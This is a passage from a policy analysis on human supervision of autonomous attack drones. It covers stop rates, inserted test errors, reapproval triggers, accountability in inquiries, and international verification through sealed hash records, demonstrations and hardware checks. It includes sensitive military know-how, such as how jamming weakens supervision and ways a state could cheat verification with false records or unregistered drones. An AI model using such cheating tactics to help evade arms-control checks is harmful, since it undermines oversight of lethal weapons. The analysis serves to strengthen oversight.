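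One senior officer should sign the whole record and accept the remaining risk in writing, including the roughly 15% of wrong attacks that will go ahead. The American counter-drone memorandum requires a named owner and a deadline for every approval hurdle, and a signed explanation from any official who rejects a request. Naming an owner is sensible, but ExecutiveGov reports no matching rule for officials who approve a request. If only refusals need a signed explanation, approving is the easier choice.

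When the twelve months end, the drones should fall back to a mode in which a person approves each attack, so that the army keeps a useful weapon while the testers finish their work. If the drones became unusable instead, a commander in the middle of a war would press for an extension without new evidence.

### Checks in service

Supervisors will behave differently in the field than in the simulated shifts, so the army has to keep measuring their performance. The stop rate, the share of attacks they stop, is the easiest figure to collect but also the easiest to misread. If the drones make 20,000 attacks a year, 100 of them on the wrong target, supervisors who perform as they did in the simulated shifts would stop 85 wrong attacks and 597 correct ones, a stop rate of 3.4%. The table shows how different changes would affect that rate.

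| What changed | Stop rate | Wrong attacks that go ahead | Inserted errors stopped, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.4% | 15 | 17 |
| The classifier makes half as many errors | 3.2% | 7 or 8 | 17 |
| A clearer picture halves the mistaken stops | 1.9% | 15 | 17 |
| Supervisors pay attention to only half the attacks | 1.7% | 57 or 58 | 8 or 9 |

A more accurate classifier hardly changes the stop rate, because most stops were mistaken. A sharp fall in the stop rate comes from a change in the supervisors, who may be seeing better or may no longer be checking. The last two rows have almost the same stop rate, but nearly four times as many wrong attacks go ahead in one as in the other.

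Inserted errors can distinguish supervisors who still perform as they did in the approval trials from those who attend to only half the attacks. Over several weeks, the console occasionally shows a recorded dive at a harvester as if it came from a real drone, then identifies it as a test once the supervisor has responded or the time has run out. Supervisors who perform as they did in the trials would stop 13 or fewer of 20 such errors about 2% of the time, compared with about 99% for those who attend to half the attacks. The console must never insert an error during a real dive, and supervisors need a standing order to stop any doubtful dive, so that nobody lets a real one continue in the belief that it is a drill.

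Units should also record how much distance each stop leaves to spare, as in the trials. If that margin shrinks from 200 m to 60 m, supervision is getting worse even though every stop still succeeds. The army could then notice the problem months before the first failure.

Link losses can undermine an approval even if the drone has not changed. In the earlier example, heavy jamming cut the share of wrong attacks that supervisors stopped from 83% to 51%. The unit should report each week the share of dives in which the link was lost, and the approval should lapse for any area where that share is well above its level in the trials.

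Errors that nobody stopped are the hardest to find, because the drone destroys itself and the wreck may lie behind enemy lines. Inspecting a random sample of strikes would achieve little. If 15 of about 19,300 strikes were wrong, an army that inspected 500 strikes would miss all 15 about two times in three. Reviewing the video is more promising. If the console showed something revealing in 94 of the 100 wrong attacks, a person with time to look could recognise up to 9 of the 15 that went ahead. At 30 seconds each, one reviewer could check all 20,000 recordings in about 167 hours. The reviewer should come from outside the unit. Video review can't reveal anything that jamming kept from reaching the console.

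The US directive makes the service that owns a weapon responsible for monitoring for changes that require more tests, and the Pentagon's test office responsible for setting standards for the data. The directive doesn't specify what to measure. The cuts to the test office make it less likely to notice if a service measures only stop rates.

### Changes that reopen approval

Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if it "substantially" differs in its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or likely enemy countermeasures. This list omits some changes that matter to a supervisor.

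| Change | What it can spoil | Would it trigger a new senior review? | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the classifier | Supervisors expect the old version's errors | If the algorithms differ substantially | Fixed test pictures and fresh supervisor trials |
| A new camera | Pictures no longer resemble the training data, or arrive later | Not in itself | Classifier tests and timing of the whole chain |
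| A new region | More farm vehicles among the targets, so more false ones | If the environment differs substantially | A count of local traffic and trials with local vehicles |
| Eight drones per supervisor instead of two | Supervisors notice errors too late | Not in itself | Supervisor trials with eight drones |

American commanders must use a weapon consistently with its testing and training, so a commander who assigned eight drones to each supervisor might well be breaking the directive. But that leaves the decision about how many drones to assign to a commander who is short of soldiers. The approval should say that it lapses if a supervisor is given a third drone.

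Changes in doctrine can also affect a weapon's approval. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting guidance to anticipate systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If a unit switched from approving each attack to monitoring, the evidence behind its drone's approval would no longer apply, even if the drone itself had not changed.

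If opponents change their camouflage every month and reapproval takes six months, either the drones will carry old software or the unit will ignore the rule. The American counter-drone memorandum addresses this delay by barring repeated safety reviews of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and by allowing interim or time-limited approvals. These provisions suit a launcher that one service has already tested for another. But nobody knows whether a retrained version of a learned classifier is materially different until they test it, so whoever wants to skip the test should have to justify doing so.

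A faster procedure for updates would be workable. A retrained classifier that correctly identifies every harvester and ambulance in the army's private test set, and performs no worse in a short trial with 20 or 30 supervisors, could go to one front for 30 days on the head of testing's signature alone. Wider or longer use would need the full record again. Testers should compare each version with the one the senior officer approved, as the directive does, rather than last month's. Otherwise ten updates could each pass as a small change and together produce a drone that nobody approved.

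This works only if the army knows which version each drone carries and what its makers trained it on. Pentagon rules in force since September 2026 require teams that write software with the help of AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules don't cover the classifiers inside weapons, but the same record would work for them.

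### Inquiries and individual responsibility

When a drone hits a harvester, investigators need the approval record, the supervisor's actions, the state of the link and the software's data, all with synchronized timestamps. The army should open an inquiry into every strike on a wrong object and every stop that came too late, whether or not anyone was hurt. Some strikes are large enough to force an inquiry, such as the one on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon is investigating that strike, which Bloomberg's report doesn't attribute to an autonomous weapon. A strike on an empty harvester on a distant road would not draw the same attention, but the same software error could cause a strike on a bus the next day.

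A useful inquiry follows the chain from the picture to the weapon, and looks for the first link that broke.

| Finding | Who has to answer first |
|---|---|
| The console showed nothing that revealed the error | The head of testing and the manufacturer |
| The supervisor was watching eight drones | The commander who exceeded the limit |
| The drone received the stop command in time and ignored it | The chief engineer |
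| The drone was flying in snow | Whoever ordered the flight |
| The picture was clear, there was time, and the supervisor did nothing | The supervisor, with the reservation below |

Even in the last case, one miss is weak evidence against the supervisor. If good supervisors miss about one error in ten, a careful one will eventually miss one, and punishing every miss will teach the others to stop everything or hide their doubts. Investigators should look at how many deliberately inserted errors the same person caught. A supervisor who caught 18 of 20 was probably unlucky, but one who caught 6 should not have been on shift, and investigators should again ask who was checking the supervisor's performance.

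Responsibility is less clear when an approval is stretched to cover changed circumstances, as in Just Security's example of a drone swarm attacking a tank formation that scatters. If the swarm hunts down the tanks one by one and breaks the law, it is uncertain whether or how the commander who approved the attack is responsible. An approval record can't settle that legal question, but it can reduce the uncertainty by stating whether the drones may pursue the tanks if the formation scatters, and who must then make a new decision.

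## How other states could check compliance

After a drone hits a harvester, the army that owns the drone can replay what its supervisor saw, but a foreign government can't. That government may have good reason to want to. The driver may have been one of its citizens, or it may supervise its own drones closely, at some military disadvantage, and suspect that a rival doesn't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the general point that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI if they can't trust other states to do the same.

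Supervision is hard to check from outside because little of it is visible. Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that the same drone can attack under remote control or by itself, and only the software differs. Inspectors could in principle read the software, but armed forces would find this far too intrusive, and the owner could load another version as soon as the inspectors left. A rule on supervision is even harder to check because a commander can break it without changing the software, for example by giving each supervisor eight drones instead of two.

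The UN expert group's definition also makes compliance harder to check. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair said on the last day of the September 2026 session that a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. Outsiders can hardly confirm a drone's capabilities in advance, so two states could disagree about which drones the rule covers before they even discussed supervision.

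### Three claims that need different evidence

A state that says its drones comply with a rule on supervision and deactivation could be making any of three claims.

- **A stop function exists.** Someone with a drone on a workbench can look for a receiver, a timer and a connection to the fuze.
- **It works in time.** This takes trials, under stated conditions, with enough stops to rule out luck.
- **People used it.** This takes evidence from real attacks that someone was watching and could have intervened.

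A state could, for example, truthfully claim that every drone has a receiver even if jamming makes the receivers useless, or that the radio link works perfectly even if no one is at the console.

### A sealed record of each attack

The most detailed proposal for checking human control comes from two physicists in ICRAC, the group of experts on military robots. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) addresses a different rule, a treaty that would ban most autonomous weapons but allow remote-controlled ones. Gubrud and Altmann thought it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous mode. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, therefore recommended a six-step scheme for checking that a person controlled each attack.

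1. The operator and the responsible commander, who may be the same person, each hold a physical key that contains an identity code. The weapon doesn't work without these codes.
2. The console records the attack, including the video and other data that the operator saw, the commands, and a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls.
3. The state keeps this record. A device called a "glass box", whose design is open to everyone, stores a short fingerprint of the record and the time of the command.
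4. The console sends the fingerprint over the radio link to a second glass box on the weapon. That box also stores the time of firing and a fingerprint of the weapon's own data.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the boxes and download the fingerprints. Altmann's 2024 version also allows them to download the fingerprints remotely.
6. If an attack looks suspicious, or comes up in a random check, the organisation asks for the full record. Altmann expects a delay of some months, probably not much more than a year, so that the record no longer helps an enemy.

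The inspectors then recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the stored one. They also check that the command came before the shot, since a later command can't have caused it.

### What a fingerprint proves

The fingerprint is the output of a "hash function", a calculation that turns any file into a short code. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whether the file is a sentence or an hour of video. If someone changes a single bit of the file, the code changes completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

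Suppose the drone hits the harvester on 3 June and inspectors ask for the record in December. If officials have edited the video to make the harvester look more like a tank, its fingerprint won't match the one from June. If the fingerprints match, the inspectors know the file existed on 3 June and nobody has altered it since.

A match doesn't prove that the file was truthful when it was sealed. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They claim only that the scheme can leave evidence that is hard to forge.

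They also write that a thief who stole the fingerprints would get only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the fingerprints, but a list of 20,000 times stored with them would show an enemy when each console was busy. A state could reduce this risk by computing one fingerprint a day from all of that day's fingerprints and lodging only that one, although a later check would then reveal how many attacks it had made that day.

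### How a state could cheat

Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically. The likeliest tricks exploit what happens before the fingerprint or outside the system altogether.

| Trick | What the inspectors would find | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with drones that have no glass box | Nothing | Compare wrecks and reported strikes with a register of drones |
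| Let software give the command, with old footage of an operator | A valid fingerprint of a false record | Unannounced visits to consoles and cameras that inspectors have sealed |
| Order operators to approve every target | A true record of someone pressing a button | Compare how long operators took and how often they refused |
| Say that the record was lost | A fingerprint without a record | Count missing records as failures above a small allowance |

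Drones without glass boxes are probably the biggest problem. Altmann considers the added cost negligible next to that of developing and maintaining remote-controlled weapons. That may hold for a large aircraft, but armies now buy hundreds of thousands of small drones, and someone would have to register them all and inspect their boxes. Gubrud expected the scheme to deter cheating, but that depends on outsiders linking a strike to a particular state, which is difficult when both sides in a war fly similar drones.

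Random checks work better against false records. If 1% of a year's 20,000 records are false, inspectors who open 300 at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, the chance drops to about 26%. In either case, inspectors would still have to recognise the record as false.

Some evidence doesn't depend on the state's records. Altmann suggests watching for reactions too fast for a human, or for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control. A limit on drones per supervisor could be checked in a similar way. If the limit is two drones per person and an opponent counts 400 searching at once, there should be at least 200 supervisors on shift, so a unit with 60 soldiers can't be keeping to the limit.

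### Using the scheme for supervised weapons

Gubrud and Altmann designed their records to show a command to fire, but a supervised autonomous weapon attacks without one, so something else would have to prompt the record. When a drone chooses a target, it could send an image of it to the console, which would seal a record of what the screen showed, who was logged in and whether that person pressed anything. The console would then send the record's digital fingerprint back to the drone as a receipt. If the drone struck without a receipt, either no console had shown the target or the receipt had never arrived.

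A record of when the picture reached the supervisor's screen and when the drone became too close to turn away could show whether the supervisor had enough time to intervene. If the gap was only 4 seconds, the supervisor had little chance to do so. Records from a whole shift could also show that one person's key was in use on eight drones at once.

However, the records contain very little evidence of how well the supervisor did the job. If the drone attacked a real tank and the supervisor did nothing, the record looks the same whether the supervisor was alert or daydreaming. The difference can show only when the drone selects a wrong target. If that happens in one attack in 200, a random sample of 300 records would contain only one or two such cases, too few for inspectors to judge an army's supervisors.

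The recorded errors an army inserts to test its supervisors would be much better evidence. The army could lodge digital fingerprints of the planned errors and their timing before each month, then lodge the results afterwards. This would prevent it from dropping sessions that went badly, and inspectors could see whether supervisors stopped 17 of 20 errors or 8. The army would still decide how difficult the errors were, so inspectors would have to view a sample.

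Jamming weakens the scheme because the receipt can't reach a drone that has lost its link. In the earlier example, jamming cut the link in 40% of all dives, which would be 8,000 of 20,000 in a year. A state that had let its drones search unsupervised could blame jamming for every missing receipt. It could not use that excuse if the rule also barred a drone without a link from starting new attacks. Every strike would then need a receipt from before the link failed, and a strike without one would break the rule whatever the reason the receipt was missing.

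A drone that destroys itself also destroys its glass box. For such weapons, Altmann proposes sending the drone's data to the control station just before the attack and computing both fingerprints there. This preserves the data but removes much of the benefit of having two boxes, because anyone who can tamper with the console can falsify both records. He says the rules for these weapons still need work. This work matters more than the guidance for larger aircraft, because the drones most likely to need supervision are often the ones that destroy themselves.

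### Weaker measures that states could adopt sooner

Nobody has built the full scheme, and it needs a treaty organisation that doesn't exist. Other measures would take less time, though most reveal less.

A published policy is the easiest evidence for other states to check, because they can hold a government to the text and notice when it changes. But a government can change its practice and leave the text alone. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that a Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the military's use of AI. A foreign government that had read only the directive on autonomous weapons would have missed this change in priorities, though the memorandum doesn't prove that supervision has weakened. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that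 voluntary measures such as the US-led political declaration are insufficient without treaty obligations and verification.

States could also exchange information about their legal reviews. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS encourages a voluntary exchange of "relevant practices", subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Other governments would learn how a state conducts its reviews, but not what it concluded about a particular drone. The exchange would be more useful if states also shared the conditions they attach to an approval, such as a maximum of two drones per supervisor, because other governments could compare these with what they see in the field.

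A demonstration in front of foreign officers would provide evidence that the stop command works. The officers could choose drones from a storeroom, watch them dive at a mock harvester and decide when the operator must press the button. They would need only a camera and a stopwatch to measure how far each drone flew before it turned away. Twenty successes in twenty trials would support only a claim that the command fails less than about 14% of the time, well above the 1% in the approval record. The host would probably refuse to demonstrate the command under realistic jamming, since that would teach its guests how to jam it.

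Recovered weapons can show whether a stop function exists. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, draws on drone forensics to argue for checking after the event. An examination might reveal that a drone had no control antenna, as with the Molniya wreck. But a receiver in the wreck wouldn't prove that anyone was using it. The side that recovers a drone is usually the enemy, so a neutral laboratory would have to examine it and someone would have to document who had handled it. Large numbers of remains can also show whether a mechanism works, as they did with the M85 bomblets in Lebanon.

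An inquiry after an incident can trace a single attack from the sensor image to the strike. The December draft says that states "must" have effective ways to investigate possible violations, but it requires only internal investigations. When the Chair presented his revised draft on 3 September 2026, he said he had shortened one paragraph to avoid dictating or interfering in internal matters, according to the United Nations transcript. With only internal investigations, other states would depend on what the army under investigation chose to publish. A compromise would let a foreign expert join the inquiry when the victims are foreign, and see the records but not copy them.

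### Chemical weapons and mines

Altmann suggests the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for his proposed treaty organisation. Under the convention, states declare their stocks and relevant factories, and international inspectors visit them. Any party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a place it suspects, though none had done so by 2025. The threat of inspection may have deterred violations, or governments may not have wanted to accuse another state and find nothing.

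A chemist can identify a nerve agent from a sample, and the agent itself is evidence of a breach. But the drones and consoles at a drone base are legal, and an inspector can't tell from them who was supervising the drones last month. Surprise inspections would be useful mainly for checking that consoles have working glass boxes and that the number of soldiers on shift fits the number of drones in the air.

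The rules on mines are less demanding. The CCW's amended protocol, which sets the self-destruction deadlines, relies on annual reports and consultation and has no inspectors. The treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions go somewhat further. According to Gubrud and Altmann, they require states to report their stocks and punish violations at home, and they provide for inquiries into suspected breaches. In practice, the main independent check has become the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, which is run by campaigners.

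Campaigners can check compliance with a mine ban because a banned mine in the ground is itself a breach, and anyone can photograph it. They could do the same for a rule that every drone must carry a receiver and a timer, but they couldn't photograph a failure to supervise. Uppsala University (2026) nonetheless sees the cluster munition treaty as a model, because it has imposed reputational costs on states that use the weapons. It suggests that willing states write a treaty for autonomous weapons by majority vote, without waiting for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Those states could try out sealed records among themselves, though the countries with the most drones would probably not take part.

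The European treaties on conventional forces offer a more modest model. Altmann notes that states exchanged photographs of their weapon types and details such as a tank's weight and gun calibre, and let each other observe manoeuvres. He would add size to the details for drones. A declaration could also list the stop functions, what the drones do by default when the link fails, and the number of drones per supervisor. Observers at an exercise could check that number by counting.

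### The objection about secrecy

Just before the group adopted its report in September 2026, Türkiye placed several understandings on record. According to the United Nations transcript, one was that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. Another was that each state conducts its legal reviews under its own obligations. Russia prefers national forms of human control, which would leave other states without a common standard to check against.

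Türkiye's concern about disclosure is reasonable. An enemy who had the classifier's code and training pictures could find out which patterns fool it, and foreign companies could copy it. But some checks don't need the code, including Gubrud and Altmann's scheme and timing deactivation with a stopwatch. Inspectors would also learn little about supervision from reading the code, and the owner could replace it the next day.

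At a demonstration, the host could also give observers a fingerprint of the drone's software without showing them the software. If investigators later extracted the same fingerprint from a wreck, they would know that the drone carried the demonstrated version. Investigators could conclude less from a different fingerprint, since armies often retrain their classifiers, but they could ask when the new version had passed its trials.

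Secrecy is a stronger objection to handing over the attack records. Altmann's delay protects tactics, which change within months, but a video also reveals how much detail the camera captures at 800 m, which may stay useful to an enemy for years. Inspectors could view the records in the owner's building and take away only their findings. A state might still claim that a record was lost to avoid showing its worst mistakes to foreigners.

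Türkiye's position hinders outsiders most by denying them access to training data. Without it, they can't tell whether the drone's classifier was ever trained on pictures of harvesters. If the host agreed, they could get much the same answer by bringing their own pictures to a demonstration and recording how the classifier labels them.

Altmann quotes an American commission on AI and national security that called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for technical ways to verify it. The commission was right about software that nobody may inspect, but a state may still be able to verify how many metres a drone flies after receiving a stop command.

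### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains why nuclear verification methods don't transfer easily to AI. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors told missile types apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, and experts from both sides could agree on the reading. No comparable instrument detects harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens, and methods for interpreting the inside of a neural network aren't yet conclusive enough. This makes it hard to verify a rule that requires a classifier to be predictable. The problem affects a time limit for stopping much less, because inspectors can physically measure seconds and metres.

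Some researchers want to build the checks into chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is mainly about data centres, but suggests that tamper-resistant devices might also enforce rules inside drones. It leaves open whether arms control commitments can be translated into rules that a device can check. A device can't check "effective supervision", but it could probably check rules such as "start no new attack without a link" and "attack nothing that the console has not shown for five seconds". A chip could enforce both rules in every drone that contained it, but a cheating state would fit a different chip.

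Factory inspections are another option. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production as highly feasible within two to four years, but says that political will and the loss of privacy would probably be large obstacles. It discusses weapons much more powerful than a tank-hunting drone. Inspectors could confirm that each model of drone leaves the factory with a separate stop receiver, but a military unit could later remove or bypass it.

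*Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (Help Net Security, June 2026) describes a proposal for states to agree first on what they will share, including model weights, code, training data and logs, with privacy protections. Türkiye has ruled out two of those four. Logs, which the sealed records would contain, matter most for supervision. The article also suggests tracking the computing power that states use for military AI. That could reveal the training of a very large model, but a classifier small enough for a drone needs too little computing power to stand out.

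At the UN talks in 2025, Brazil submitted a working paper on using a robotics standard from IEEE, the engineers' association, for confidence-building. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation, lists the paper among the session's documents. A shared vocabulary would at least ensure that two armies mean the same thing by "stop". The UN group's new two-year mandate allows it to take up verification, though the Chair's summary of the elements agreed in September didn't mention verification. States could begin trials without waiting for the group. Altmann points to the exercises in which Britain and Norway practised verifying nuclear disarmament, and two friendly armies could test sealed drone records in the same way.

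### Which measure supports which claim

| Measure | A stop function exists | It works in time | People used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | A promise only | A promise only | A promise only |
| Exchange of legal review practice | Weak support | Weak, unless states share trial results | No |
| Observed demonstration | Yes, for the drones on show | Yes, for the conditions on show | No |
| Recovered weapon | Yes | Sometimes, if there are many remains | Rarely, if a memory chip survives |
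| Inquiry with outside experts | Yes | For the attack in question | For the attack in question |
| Sealed attack records | Yes, if they include stops | Partly, from the times of real stops | Yes, but not how attentively |
| Sealed results of inserted errors | No | Partly, from the supervisors' response times | Yes, including how well |
| Chip that enforces rules | Yes, where fitted | Only for rules it can check | No |

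States can conclude more from some of these measures by combining them. A demonstration applies only to the drones on show, but if their software fingerprint matches one taken from a wreck, the results also apply to the drone that hit the harvester. If the attack record then shows the harvester on the screen for 16 seconds and no stop command, investigators can rule out a missing or broken stop function and focus on the supervisor and the orders the supervisor had received.
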